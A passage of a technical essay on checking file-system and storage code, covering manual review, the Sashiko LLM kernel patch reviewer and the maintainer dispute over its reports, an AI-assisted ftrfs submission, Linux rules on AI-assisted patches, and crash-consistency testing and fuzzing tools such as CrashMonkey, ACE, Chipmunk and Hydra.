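Suppose the first `flush_drive_cache()` were missing. The other five lines would still do what their names suggest, and the code would still wait for the drive to signal completion. But the commit record might reach the medium before the data, and recovery after a power failure could then copy garbage into the file.

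No line in the shorter version is wrong, so a reviewer notices the omission only by knowing that the whole entry must be durable before the commit record and looking for the line that ensures it. A missing flush isn't always a fault, and the reviewer has to open other files to find out. A function called from this one may do the flushing, the commit request may carry a flag that makes the drive flush first, or recovery may rely on a checksum, as in ext4.

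Checking locks requires the same kind of reconstruction. For each piece of shared data, the reader must work out what another thread could see halfway through an update. The OpenZFS fault arose from two pieces of code that each looked reasonable alone.

Error paths make review harder because every call that can fail adds another route through the function. On each route, the code must release its locks and either undo or record any partial work. The early return in ext4's fast commit code was a mistake of this kind. Some code also looks safer than it is, such as the `with conn:` blocks that open no transaction in autocommit mode.

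### How fast people can read, and what they find

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, measured how reading speed affects the number of defects that reviewers find. They studied two sets of 371 and 246 programs from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers review their own work and record their time and mistakes. Code reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects. Faster reviews were less effective, even after accounting for differences in ability.

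Even at a recommended pace, reviewers may miss nearly half of the defects. The reviewed programs were small exercises that the reviewers had written themselves, and someone new to a file system has more to learn before reviewing it. At 200 lines an hour, reviewing SpecFS's 4,300 lines would take more than 21 hours.

Many changes made during code review have little to do with faults. In *Modern Code Reviews in Open-Source Projects*, Beller, Bacchelli and colleagues (2014) classified more than 1,400 changes that developers made during review in two projects. About three quarters improved the code's maintainability, such as its naming or structure, and the rest altered what it did. Maintainability changes are useful, but a long review discussion is weak evidence that anybody checked the write order.

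Reviewers also have limited time. In November 2026, a reviewer of the Linux kernel's memory-management code stepped down because of the volume of poor AI-written patches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties*. One response is to have a model do some of the reading, and the Linux kernel has the most detailed public record of how well that works.

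### Sashiko's eleven stages

Linux developers send patches to public mailing lists, where others comment on them before a maintainer, the person responsible for one part of the kernel, accepts them. Since March 2026, an automated reviewer called Sashiko has examined these patches too. Roman Gushchin and his colleagues at Google built it, and the Linux Foundation owns the project. Google pays for the computing, according to the Linux Foundation's *About Sashiko*.

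Sashiko doesn't simply ask a model whether a patch looks right. It works through eleven stages, which the project's own documentation, the Linux Foundation's *Sashiko*, lists:

- Stages 1 and 2 examine the purpose and design of the change, and whether the code matches the author's description.
- Stage 3 traces the execution of the code, looking for logic errors, unchecked return values and unhandled error paths.
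- Stages 4 to 7 cover memory and other resources, locking, security, and access to hardware.
- Stages 8 to 10 merge duplicate concerns, check them against the code and against the concerns that earlier stages dismissed, filter out false positives, and estimate severity.
- Stage 11 turns the remaining findings into an email with comments on individual lines.

The stage descriptions therefore explicitly include locks and error paths, but not the order in which writes reach the disk. Stage 7 checks memory barriers, but these control the order of memory accesses, not when a drive moves data from its cache to the storage medium.

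Sashiko also uses prompts for individual parts of the kernel, which could fill the gap. Chris Mason, a kernel developer, began writing them. At the launch, Gushchin said that some subsystems had good prompts and some did not. He thought that even a short list of concepts that are hard to grasp from the code could help a lot. For a file system, that list would include the rule that a log entry must be durable before its commit record.

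### Finding 53.6% of 1,000 known bugs

When kernel developers fix a bug, they often add a "Fixes" tag that names the earlier change that caused it. Gushchin took the 1,000 most recent fixes with this tag, unfiltered, and tested whether Sashiko could find the original bugs. Using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sashiko found 53.6% of them. The share of real faults that a checking method reports is called its recall.

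A couple of months before the launch, the figure had been in the low 30s. Gushchin attributes the increase to better models, prompts and review procedure. In his launch message, which Stoakes (2026) quotes in *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, he also says that 100% may be impossible because some of the bugs, such as tricky build failures and performance problems, are very hard or impossible to see by reading code.

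Gushchin selected only bugs that were fixed after entering the kernel, so human reviewers had missed all 1,000 of them. The benchmark leaves out every bug that reviewers caught on the mailing list, and Sashiko might have missed many of those. The result therefore doesn't show that Sashiko is "in some sense" already above the human level, as the project's documentation concludes. It is still a good reason to use Sashiko alongside human reviewers, since Sashiko found more than half of the 1,000 bugs they had missed.

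The benchmark also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed yet, which matters particularly for storage. For example, a benchmark compiled from fixed bugs in early 2023 could not have included the OpenZFS fault.

Suppose, for illustration, that a quarter of all faults are still unnoticed and that Sashiko would find 20% of them. Its recall over all faults would then be 0.75 × 53.6% + 0.25 × 20%, or about 45%. The bias could also go the other way, because a fault in an error path that almost never runs may go unnoticed for years but be easy to find for a model that reads every path. Neither the launch message nor the documentation gives a separate figure for file systems, so the recall for storage faults is unknown.

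### The dispute over binding reports

A reviewer that reports many false problems uses up the time it should save. Lorenzo Stoakes, who maintains part of the kernel's memory-management code, tried Sashiko when it launched and found it useful but noisy. He planned to fix some bugs it had found in his own patches. But he thought it was too early to send its reviews by email, and he found it much noisier than Mason's prompts run through Claude.

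Within a week Stoakes was arguing about it with Andrew Morton, the lead maintainer of memory management. Stoakes said Morton had told contributors that he wouldn't take their patches unless they responded to everything Sashiko reported. In a message to the memory-management list on 23 March, Morton (2026) cited what he called Rule #1, "don't add bugs", and wrote that if half of the tool's reports were right, that was enough to justify checking them.

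He then counted the replies to his own emails that mentioned Sashiko. In 22 cases the patch authors agreed that changes were needed, in two they said none were, and one reply was unclear. Another 10 to 15 emails had no reply yet. Stoakes answered the next day that including ten unanswered emails makes it 22 out of 35, or 63%. This count also treats a review as a success if just one of its comments is right. In his experience, only about half of the individual comments had any validity.

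These two figures are compatible. If each comment has an even chance of being right, independently of the others, a review with three comments has a 7 in 8 chance of at least one being right. Morton was judging whether a review is worth opening, while Stoakes was judging how much work it takes to answer everything in it.

Later figures are better. LWN reported from the 2026 Linux summit on storage, file systems and memory management that about 10% of findings were false positives over 1,500 threads, and that severe reports were about 97% accurate. The published measurements use different units, which explains part of the spread:

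| Source | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sashiko's benchmark | Known bugs that it found | 53.6% of 1,000 |
| Morton | Replies agreeing that a patch needed changes | 22 of 25 |
| Stoakes | Reviews with at least one correct comment, counting ten unanswered emails | 22 of 35 |
| Stoakes | Individual comments with some validity | About 50% |
| Sashiko's documentation | False positives in limited manual checks | Within 20%, mostly debatable cases |
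| 2026 summit | False positives over 1,500 threads | About 10% |
| 2026 summit | Accuracy of severe reports | About 97% |

Only the first row concerns missed faults. A tool can be right in 97% of its severe reports and still miss most severe faults.

Stoakes had objections that a lower error rate would only partly resolve. A newcomer might revise a patch repeatedly to fix problems that didn't exist. The tool might contradict a human maintainer, or a patch might quietly miss a release because its author hadn't answered a false report. Some reports are so complicated that only an expert can judge them, which adds work for people already short of time. He proposed letting the maintainers of each area decide, considering only reports of high or critical severity that they could confirm quickly.

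That proposal fits the summit's figures, but it depends on the tool's severity estimates. If the tool rated a missing flush as minor because its consequences appear only after a power failure, a maintainer following the proposal would skip the report.

Morton had suggested that authors wait 24 hours after posting, read the AI review, perhaps prepare a new version, and repeat. As of 28 May, he wrote, he knew of no team that had made Sashiko mandatory, though he still found it very helpful.

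### Different findings on a second run

Stoakes also objected that running the model again often produces new points, so a patch might never be finished. The project's documentation confirms that Sashiko may find a bug in one run and miss it in the next, given the same input.

How much a second run helps depends on whether the model misses the same bugs each time. If every bug in the benchmark had the same 53.6% chance of detection in each run, two independent runs would together find 78% of them. If the model found some bugs easily and always missed the rest, a second run would add almost nothing. The true figure is probably between these two, but a single benchmark score isn't enough to estimate it. Each extra run also adds false positives. Keeping only the findings that several runs share avoids this but loses some real bugs.

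Networking maintainer Jakub Kicinski described another approach in August 2026. The developers run several leading models on each patch to filter out invented findings, according to *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews* (Posch, 2026). This can help if the models make different mistakes. It is less useful for catching a missing flush if none of them has learned the ordering rule.

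### What 466 findings were about

Maintainers might be frustrated by more than wrong reports. Exelbierd (2026), who works on Linux at Microsoft, wondered in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* whether patch authors were getting reports of other people's bugs, and whether the same bugs kept coming up. Exelbierd extracted 466 findings from 204 reviews on the memory-management list and sorted them with about 50 text patterns, such as "this patch adds" or "not introduced by this patch".

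About 72% of the findings concerned the submitted change, 12% its interaction with existing code, and 9% older bugs nearby. The patterns matched none of the rest. Only 19% of reviews mentioned older bugs, but in those reviews the bugs took up 28% of the text on average, and in a few more than three quarters. The author then has to deal with somebody else's bug to get a small change accepted. For storage this can still be a good use of time, since people may reread old code only when a patch touches it.

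The findings about interactions were the longest, averaging 103 words against 74 for those about the patch itself, because they also have to describe the existing behaviour. Exelbierd thinks they are the hardest for a human reviewer to produce. A missing flush or an unsafe check like the one in OpenZFS would fall into this category.

Exelbierd found little repetition in Sashiko's reviews. Among 16 parts of the kernel with at least five reviewed patches each, only one pair of findings was very similar, and it came from two similar patches by the same author. Repeated findings therefore added little noise, but their rarity may also mean that Sashiko reports an old bug in one review and misses it in the next. Exelbierd's analysis doesn't establish whether this happens, and it doesn't measure whether the findings were correct.

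### What reviewers asked about ftrfs

Reviewers can also reject code before they read it closely. On 13 April 2026, Aurélien Desbrieres (2026) sent kernel developers the first version of ftrfs, a file system for satellites and other places where radiation flips bits in memory chips. It follows a 2015 research design and uses a Reed–Solomon code, which stores extra bytes that the system can use to repair damaged ones.

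The description listed reading files as done, along with a "write path" made up of operations such as creating and deleting files. As evidence, it reported that the file system could be mounted and its empty directory listed. Pedro Falcato, a kernel developer, could find no way in the code to read or write a file's contents. The source file for operations on ordinary files was 25 lines long. Falcato asked, "Did you test this?" and linked to xfstests, the test suite that SpecFS's developers used. The code could compute the Reed–Solomon bytes but not yet use them to repair anything.

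The other questions were mainly about whether ftrfs should exist. Falcato asked who would use it. Darrick Wong suggested adding error correction to btrfs, an existing Linux file system, so that Desbrieres could concentrate on reading and writing data correctly instead of reimplementing everything else. Andreas Dilger, a long-standing ext4 developer, warned that bugs in a new file system could be as fatal to a satellite as the radiation. He wrote that, as a rule of thumb, file systems take about ten years to mature.

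Desbrieres replied that safety standards for aviation and space require someone to audit all of the code. He put ext4 at about 100,000 lines and promised to keep ftrfs under 5,000. At Kemerer and Paulk's rate, reading ext4 would take about 500 hours and reading ftrfs under 25. This is a fair argument for small systems, but it doesn't address Dilger's point, because the OpenZFS check was only a few lines long and developers misunderstood it for years.

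These answers came only with the third version, which Desbrieres posted on 14 April, less than 22 hours after the first. It had grown from 1,538 lines to 2,122, which would take nearly 11 hours to read at the same rate, and it added file reading and writing, renaming, and the missing repair code. Desbrieres disclosed the use of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and reported having reviewed, tested and debugged every patch. For testing, Desbrieres listed equivalents of three xfstests tests, whereas SpecFS's developers had run 754.

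Falcato formally rejected it, objecting that Desbrieres had sent three versions in a day without replying to the reviewers. When another developer pointed out that the 2015 paper did describe a use, Falcato said he wanted to know about actual or planned users, or a history of people running the code outside the kernel. Desbrieres acknowledged that he had no firm commitments from users and should have answered the first reviews before sending a second version.

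The discussion of the two descriptions barely mentioned power failures. One developer said in passing that the intended users might not need journaling. The third version includes a "Radiation Event Journal", but this only records which errors the system corrected. It is not a write-ahead log and offers no protection if the power fails halfway through an update. The reviewers had good reasons to stop before reaching write order, so their rejection is no evidence of whether ftrfs would survive a crash.

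### The kernel's rules on AI-assisted patches

Falcato's complaint about unanswered questions resembles concerns that kernel developers debated the year before. In *On the use of LLM assistants for kernel development*, Corbet (2025) reported on LWN that several developers expected patches that their senders couldn't explain. One worried that contributors would just pass his questions back to the model. Al Viro argued that somebody must be able to answer active questioning about any patch, whoever or whatever wrote it.

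The rules that followed, in the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, make the human sender fully responsible for AI-generated code. The sender must review all of it and make sure it complies with the kernel's licence. An AI agent must not add a "Signed-off-by" line, because only a person can legally certify their right to contribute the code. If an AI assistant finds a bug that isn't trivial, it must try to write a program that demonstrates the bug, then fix it and test the fix. It must also state what it could not build or test, and it may not send anything itself.

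These rules determine who is responsible for a fault, but they don't show that anyone looked for faults. Desbrieres made the required statement about ftrfs, but a maintainer's only direct way to check such a statement is to ask questions.

The rules on disclosure have been less stable. The version for Linux 7.0 required contributors to name the tool and model in an "Assisted-by" tag. In July 2026, Jeff Layton proposed removing the tag because many people didn't use it, it advertised AI companies, and nobody had a clear purpose for the information. Pinchart (2026) pointed out in reply that a separate document on generated content would still ask for disclosure. Corbet (2026) circulated another patch that month, which shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". At least one maintainer was already deleting the tags before accepting patches.

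The rules still included the short form in September, but in October Sasha Levin proposed dropping the tag altogether. Only about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the upcoming Linux 7.3 carried it, and developers believed that actual AI use was much higher, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, opposed restrictions on particular tools and argued that what matters is whether developers understand their code. The current rules no longer mention the tag.

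Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) quotes an LWN report of a suggestion to put this in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches. That helps a reviewer decide how closely to read, but it leaves the information out of the permanent description of each change. In the 2025 debate, Steve Rostedt wanted tags to help spot patterns of bugs from a particular tool, and Kees Cook saw them as useful for finding all of that tool's patches. If a model turns out to omit flushes regularly, developers may now have to search old emails to find the other code it wrote.

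## Testing storage code by simulating crashes

A crash test runs the code, works out what the disk could hold if the power failed, and checks what the file system recovers from it. It can expose a missing flush that nobody noticed when reading the code. Software can simulate the power failure by recording the writes and replaying them onto a virtual disk.

Linux developers used to do little crash testing. In *Finding Crash-Consistency Bugs with Bounded Black-Box Crash Testing*, Mohan, Martinez and colleagues (2018) reported that only 26 of the 482 general tests in the xfstests suite concerned crashes. Developers usually added these tests after users reported bugs, to keep the same bugs from returning. To look for unreported bugs, the team built ACE, which generates short sequences of file operations, and CrashMonkey, which simulates crashes while those operations run.

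### How CrashMonkey tests one workload

A workload is a sequence of file-system operations, such as creating a file, renaming it and calling fsync. A persistence point is a call to fsync or one of its relatives, fdatasync and sync. CrashMonkey tests a workload in five steps:

1. It runs the workload on a small, new file system. A layer between the file system and the disk records every block write and adds a marker when a persistence point completes.
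2. At the persistence point, it makes a reference copy by unmounting the file system cleanly, so that all pending changes reach the disk.
3. It returns to the original disk contents and replays the recorded writes up to the marker. The result is a crash state, since the file system never had a chance to shut down.
4. It mounts the file system from this state, which triggers the file system's own recovery code, such as the replay of its log.
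5. It compares the recovered files with the reference copy, including their contents, sizes and link counts. It also checks that files and directories can still be changed, because some bugs leave a directory that nobody can remove.

The comparison in step 5 is the test's oracle. It covers only files and directories that the workload explicitly persisted, because a file system may lose the others. CrashMonkey makes these comparisons itself instead of relying on fsck.

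### How ACE limits the workloads

The number of possible workloads is infinite, so Mohan and colleagues looked for sensible limits by studying 26 crash bugs that users had reported in Linux file systems over five years. All 26 involved a crash right after a persistence point, and 24 needed at most three core operations on an empty file system. One of the remaining two needed 3,000 existing hard links (extra names for a file), and the other needed a special command to drop cached data.

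These findings suggested bounded exhaustive testing, or testing every case within stated limits. By default, ACE uses at most three core operations, a handful of files in two directories, and a new 100 MB file system. Writes may only append to a file or overwrite its beginning, middle or end.

ACE builds each workload in four phases. Suppose it first picks the operations rename and link. It then chooses their arguments, for example renaming A/foo to B/bar and linking B/bar to A/bar. Next it adds persistence points, perhaps a sync after the rename and an fsync of A/bar at the end. Finally it adds the operations the workload needs to run, which here create both directories and A/foo. These added operations don't count towards the limit of three.

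The team ran the workloads on 780 virtual machines, spread over 65 physical ones. The times in the table are for one file system.

| Core operations | Workloads | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One | 300 | 1 minute |
| Two | 254,000 | 3.6 hours |
| Three, all writing or allocating file contents | 120,000 | 1.7 hours |
| Three, chosen from write, link, unlink and rename | 1.5 million | 21 hours |
| Three, only link and rename, with a deeper directory | 1.5 million | 21 hours |
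| Total | 3.37 million | 48 hours |

Testing every workload with three operations would have meant running about 25 million of them, so the team restricted which operations could appear together. It estimated that renting equivalent machines would cost $861 for the workloads it ran and about $6,400 for the complete set, at 2018 prices.

### Known bugs and new ones

The tools reproduced 24 of the 26 known bugs. The team had chosen the limits partly so that ACE would generate the workloads behind those bugs, so the tools would not necessarily find 92% of unknown ones.

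The new bugs that CrashMonkey and ACE found are better evidence. Ten were in mature Linux file systems, eight in btrfs and two in F2FS, a file system for flash storage. Seven of the btrfs bugs had been present since 2014. An eleventh bug was in FSCQ, a file system with a machine-checked proof. The tools found no new bugs in ext4 or xfs, but they ran only workloads of one or two operations on those two.

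Three of the ten bugs needed only one core operation, so the 300 smallest workloads were enough to expose them. Developers had already fixed one F2FS bug in fallocate, the system call that reserves space for a file, for one of the call's options, but the same bug remained with another option. A person reviewing the earlier fix would have had to think of the other options, whereas a generator can try them all.

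One of the btrfs bugs shows how unlikely a hand-written test would be to find them. The workload is:

```
mkdir A
create A/bar
fsync A/bar
mkdir B
create B/bar
rename B/bar to A/bar
create A/foo
fsync A/foo
fsync A
(crash)
```

The third line makes A/bar durable. The rename then replaces it with a different file, also named bar. A rename should be atomic, so after a crash either the old file or the new one must exist. When btrfs recovered from this crash state, it restored A/foo but neither version of bar. CrashMonkey reported the missing file because the reference copy contained it.

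The bug appears only if the workload calls fsync on an unrelated file in the same directory, here A/foo. It also undermines the usual precaution of writing a new file and renaming it over the old one.

### Why a missing flush can still pass

By default, CrashMonkey simulates crashes only after fsync returns, so it would miss the faulty log code from the discussion of review, which omits the flush before the commit record. A crash is dangerous to that code only while fsync is running, because the flush after the commit record makes everything durable before fsync returns.

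CrashMonkey would also fail to detect that the final flush was missing. Without that flush, fsync could return while the commit record was still in the drive's volatile cache, but CrashMonkey replays every recorded write up to the marker as if all of them had reached the medium. Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the core logging mechanism works and look for faults in the rest of the file system.

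*CrashMonkey and ACE*, a longer account from 2019 by Mohan, Martinez and colleagues, adds a mode that simulates crashes in the middle of an operation. This mode divides the recorded writes into groups, each ending with a flush or a forced write. It replays some of the groups in full, then a random selection of writes from the next group. If the flush before the commit record is missing, the log entry and its commit record fall into the same group. The tool can then keep the commit record and drop the data, the combination that makes recovery copy garbage.

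The difficulty is again the number of crash states, which can reach 2ⁿ for a group of n writes. The team eventually reduced the time for one test from 4.6 to 1.5 seconds. Even at that speed, testing all the states of 20 unordered writes would take about 18 days. A flush after the tenth write would reduce the number of states from about a million to about 2,000, and the time to under an hour. Code with too few flushes is therefore more dangerous and also takes longer to test.

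This mode also needs more human work because the user has to write the checks by hand. If the power fails during a write, the file may correctly contain the old data, the new data or part of each, so a single reference copy is no longer enough. The mode found no new bugs.

The team also trained a small neural network to predict which crash states were worth testing. On states derived from 13 known btrfs bugs, it missed 0.07% of the bad ones and filtered out 84% of the harmless ones. When the team tuned it to filter out 92%, it missed 23% of the bad ones. Most of the data were reordered copies of about 40,000 real crash states, so the network might do worse on an unfamiliar kind of bug.

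### Pruning the crash states

Crashes in the middle of an operation matter more for persistent memory, which the processor accesses like ordinary memory but which keeps its contents without power. File systems for it often promise that the effects of every system call are durable when it returns, without an fsync. Intel has cancelled its persistent-memory product, but researchers developed several ways to reduce the number of crash states to test for these file systems.

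LeBlanc, Pailoor and colleagues (2023) point out in *Chipmunk* that writing 1 KB to a file can involve 128 separate 8-byte stores, which gives 2¹²⁸ combinations of stores that could survive a crash. Their tool, also called Chipmunk, treats data from the same file write as one unit, because they expect a few states with missing data to reveal as much as all of them. Metadata operations had three writes in progress on average and ten at most, so Chipmunk can try every combination of those writes.

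It can also limit how many of the pending writes it replays at once. With 20 writes pending and a limit of two, there are 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 combinations instead of about a million. Chipmunk found 23 bugs in five of the seven file systems tested, and a limit of two was enough to expose all of them. This is encouraging, but the team applied that limit in all its tests with randomly generated workloads, so those tests could not have revealed a bug that needs three writes. Its tests with ACE's workloads had no limit.

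Eleven of the 23 bugs appeared only after a crash during a system call. In NOVA, one of the file systems, rename deleted the old name directly but recorded the new one through the log. If only the deletion reached storage before the crash, the file had neither name after recovery. Chipmunk detected this by checking whether the recovered state matched the state either before or after the call.

Nineteen of the bugs were logic errors that adding flushes would not fix. NOVA-Fortis, a version of NOVA with checksums and extra copies to protect against media failure, had all of NOVA's bugs and four more, mostly because it didn't update the data together with its checksum or copy. Changes that add protection therefore need crash tests as much as other changes do.

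Chipmunk's results provide a separate check on ACE's limits. ACE's workloads exposed 19 of the 23 bugs in less than three hours of processor time. The other four needed only two or three core operations, but they involved details that ACE leaves out, such as opening the same file twice.

A newer tool, Silhouette, prunes further by first checking whether the file system follows the rules of its protection mechanism. With a log, for example, each entry must be durable before the file system changes the data in its final place. Silhouette checks this from a record of the stores and flushes, so it can detect a missing flush without simulating a crash. If the rules hold, Silhouette doesn't reorder the stores they cover.

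For each remaining store, Silhouette tries two crash states. One contains that store and no other pending store, while the other contains every pending store except that one. For n stores, this gives 2n states instead of 2ⁿ, so ten stores need 20 states instead of 1,024. This approach works well when one store determines whether the others are safe to use, such as a flag that marks data as valid.

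Testing only *Silhouette*'s two patterns can miss bugs when the order of several stores matters. Suppose a system keeps two copies of a record, each with its own checksum, and does not make the first copy durable before it updates the second. A crash could leave new data with an old checksum in both copies. Neither pattern produces that state, so *Silhouette* adds a separate rule for replicated data.

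For the same workloads on NOVA, Silhouette needed about 14,000 crash states, while Chipmunk generated 3.4 million. Much of the difference comes from skipping repeated operations. When Chipmunk skipped them too, it needed only 61,000. In a timed comparison, Silhouette found ten bugs in 17 minutes and Chipmunk found six in 164 minutes. Across three file systems, Silhouette found all the bugs that two earlier tools had reported and 15 new ones, two of which affected only performance. To use it, however, developers must compile the file system with extra instrumentation and identify the data structures that make up its log.

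These methods reduce the number of states, but Wang and colleagues note that crash testing still faces a combinatorial increase in both crash states and the states a system can reach in normal use. Work on the problem continues with tools such as *Themis* (2026), a model checker that systematically explores the possible states of file systems.

### ALICE and the programs above the file system

A program can lose data in a crash even when the file system it uses is correct. *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal* (Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2014) compared six Linux file systems in 16 configurations. If a program added data to one file and then renamed another, ext3 in its "ordered" mode saved the changes to disk in that order. Ext4's mode of the same name did so only if the user set a special option. A program that relied on the order could therefore work on ext3 but lose data in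 a crash on ext4.

The tool ALICE tests a program without tying the test to one file system. The user provides the program's initial files, a workload script and a checker script. ALICE records the program's system calls, such as writes, renames and fsync calls. It uses them to construct states that a file system might leave after a crash, making deliberately pessimistic assumptions about order and atomicity. It runs the checker on each state.

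For GDBM, a small database library, the example workload stores one item, asks GDBM to make it durable and prints "Done". After the simulated crash, the checker reopens the database. If "Done" was printed before the crash, the database must contain exactly one item. The checker has to take the message into account because losing the item could be acceptable if the crash happened before "Done" was printed.

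Pillai and colleagues found 60 vulnerabilities in 11 programs, including SQLite, PostgreSQL and the version-control system Git. About half could cause failures on Linux file systems of the time, and the rest only on a file system with weaker guarantees. In Git, a file's new name could reach the disk before data that Git had already added to other files, and a crash in between could leave the repository unable to accept commits. Seven of the programs could lose changes that users would probably expect to survive a crash, often because the programs had not flushed a directory to disk.

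*Scalable and Accurate Application-Level Crash-Consistency Testing via Representative Testing* (Gu, Neal and colleagues, 2025) describes a RocksDB bug with the same kind of omission. RocksDB, a widely used storage engine, keeps a small file that points to its current metadata. To update this file, it writes a new version, renames it over the old one and calls fsync on the directory. On one rare code path, it skipped the fsync, so a crash could undo the rename after the function had returned.

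Their tool, Pathfinder, reduces the number of crash states to test by grouping related system calls, usually those made by the same function. Suppose one run of a function makes all the updates that another makes, with no additional ordering between them. The crash states of the first run then cover those of the second, so Pathfinder tests only the first. In the RocksDB example, it would test the run without the directory fsync, because that run allows more outcomes. But Pathfinder can test the rare path only if the workload reaches it at least once.

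Pathfinder found 18 bugs, seven of them new, in eight systems. On ordinary database applications, it found four times as many bugs as ALICE within two hours. It treats two calls from the same line of code as equivalent even if they write different data, so it could miss a bug that depends on particular values.

### What a clean result rules out

A crash test that finds nothing shows only that its oracle detected no failure within the test's bounds and under its model of the device. The bounds, the device model and the oracle each leave out some faults that have affected real systems.

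The bounds exclude the btrfs bug that needed 3,000 hard links. They also exclude faults that depend on several programs using a file system at once, because ACE's workloads run one operation after another. The OpenZFS fault depended on the timing of such simultaneous use, and it needed no crash.

The device model determines what the simulated disk can do. CrashMonkey's default mode assumes that every write issued before the persistence point has reached the medium. But a real drive might ignore a flush command or return an error. In the PostgreSQL case, for example, a write failed while the computer was still running, and a tester that simulates only power failures cannot reproduce that.

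The correct result after a crash depends on what the file system guarantees. Suppose a program creates a file foo, gives it a second name A/bar, calls fsync on foo, and the power fails. If only foo remains, btrfs has a bug, because its developers intend fsync to preserve all of a file's names. Ext4 doesn't guarantee this, so the same result is acceptable there. Mohan and colleagues had to ask each file system's developers what it guaranteed, and some wrote their guarantees down for the first time as a result.

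Another weakness of CrashMonkey's reference copy is that it comes from the file system under test. If the file system stores zeros in place of data even without a crash, both the reference copy and the recovered file will contain zeros, and comparing them won't reveal the bug. Storage code therefore needs ordinary functional tests as well as crash tests.

### Testing every AI-written change

For a file system, much of this testing can run automatically whenever a model submits a change. Chidambaram's message to Linux developers, *Crashmonkey and Ace*, described a single command that runs more than 300 simple workloads in about 35 minutes on one processor core. This is slow for someone waiting for the result but practical for an automated check before a change is merged.

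The two-operation workloads took about 2,800 hours of virtual-machine time in the 2018 experiment, or about $64 per file system at the hourly price the team used. A project could run the smallest set on every change and the larger sets each night or before a release.

Applications need more preparation than file systems:

| Part of the test | File system | Application |
|---|---|---|
| Workloads | ACE generates them | A developer writes them |
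| Crash states | CrashMonkey builds them from recorded block writes | ALICE or Pathfinder builds them from recorded system calls |
| Expected result | CrashMonkey takes it from the reference copy, once developers have settled the guarantees | A developer writes a checker |
| Finding the cause | A developer investigates, with a workload that reproduces the failure | ALICE links the failure to lines of source code |

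Only some of the AI-written file systems described earlier would have been ready for such a test. SpecFS has no direct access to a disk, so CrashMonkey would have no block writes to record. CrashMonkey's recording layer is a Linux kernel module, so testing the OpenBSD driver would require a version for OpenBSD. The third version of ftrfs could write files, so running the smallest set of workloads on it would have given reviewers some evidence about crashes before they spent hours reading the code.

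ACE supports 14 file-system operations. If a model adds a new operation, or a new option to an existing one, ACE will not test it until someone extends the generator. The F2FS bug shows that one untested option can be enough to lose the benefit of an earlier fix.

A language model could also write an application's workload and checker. This could save much of the remaining manual work, but the model may make the same mistake in both the program and its test. If it wrongly treats a rename as durable as soon as the call returns, it may leave out the directory fsync and write a checker that accepts the old file after a crash. Someone who knows what the application's users have been promised should at least review the checker, which is usually much shorter than the code it tests.

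## Fuzzing, reference models and simulation

ACE tries every workload within its limits and none outside them. A fuzzer is not exhaustive, but it can reach longer and more unusual cases. It runs the program on many randomly generated inputs and uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones.

### The coverage-guided loop

Most fuzzers are guided by coverage, a record of which branches of the code a run took. The developer compiles the program with extra instructions that record this, and the fuzzer then repeats four steps:

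1. It picks a saved input and changes it at random, for example by flipping a bit.
2. It runs the program on the changed input.
3. If the run took a branch that no earlier run had taken, it saves the input for further changes. Otherwise it discards the input.
4. If the run failed, it reports the input to the developer.

The third step makes the search practical. Suppose some faulty code runs only if three bytes have particular values, and the program checks them one after another. A random guess gets all three right about once in 256³ tries, or about 17 million. With coverage, the fuzzer can detect when the first byte is right, because the program goes on to the second check. It saves that input and works on the second byte. If it changed only the byte that mattered next, it would need about 256 tries for each, or 768 in total.

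### Disk images and system calls

A file system's inputs are the contents of the disk when the operating system mounts it and the system calls that programs make afterwards. Syzkaller, Google's fuzzer for operating-system kernels, mainly fuzzes the system calls. Developers describe each call and its arguments in a small language, so that syzkaller can, for example, open a file and pass the result to a later write.

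Janus, a fuzzer built at Georgia Tech (2019), varies the file-system image and the system calls together. *Finding Semantic Bugs in File Systems with an Extensible Fuzzing Framework* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reports that Janus found 90 bugs, all memory errors. The same group then built Hydra, which also looks for other kinds of fault. *Finding Bugs in File Systems with an Extensible Fuzzing Framework* (Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of Hydra.

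Most of a disk image is file contents or empty space, and only about 1% is metadata. Hydra finds the metadata with a parser written for each file system and changes random bytes there. It then recalculates the checksums, because the file system would otherwise reject most of the images immediately. Hydra also tracks which files and directories exist, so that its system calls refer to real ones. It changes the image first, then the arguments of existing calls, and adds new calls only when neither leads to new branches in the code.

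About three quarters of the bugs that Hydra found required both a damaged file-system image and a particular sequence of system calls. These bugs matter most when a disk is already corrupted or an attacker has tampered with it.

Syzkaller runs many tests before it restarts its virtual machine, so a failure may depend on thousands of earlier calls and be hard to reproduce. Hydra avoids this by running the kernel's file-system code as an ordinary program and starting a fresh copy for every test. It runs 104 tests a second this way, whereas starting a fresh virtual machine for each test would allow fewer than one.

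### Silent faults and Hydra's checkers

By default, a fuzzer reports crashes, hangs and errors that a sanitizer detects. A file system that returns the wrong bytes causes none of these. Hydra found the following example in btrfs:

```
mkdir A
sync
create A/x
write 4,000 bytes to A/x, starting at byte 4,000
fdatasync A/x
truncate A/x to 3,000 bytes
rename A/x to y
fsync y
(crash)
```

The file was 8,000 bytes long after the write and 3,000 after the truncation. Once fsync returned, the 3,000-byte length should have been durable, but btrfs recovered the file at 8,000 bytes. The file system kept running normally and reported no error. The xfstests suite and fsck both missed the fault, which developers had introduced while fixing an earlier crash bug.

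Hydra caught it because developers can plug in separate checkers, each with its own rule for what counts as a failure. Kim and colleagues used four:

| Checker | What it detects | New faults |
|---|---|---|
| KASan, the kernel's memory sanitizer | Use of memory outside its bounds or after its release | 123 |
| Checks that file-system developers had written into their own code | Broken internal rules, such as a corrupt index of a file's blocks | 23 |
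| SymC3, written for Hydra | A state after a crash that the file system's promises don't allow | 11 |
| SibylFS, a formal model of the POSIX standard for system calls | A result that the standard doesn't allow | 4 |

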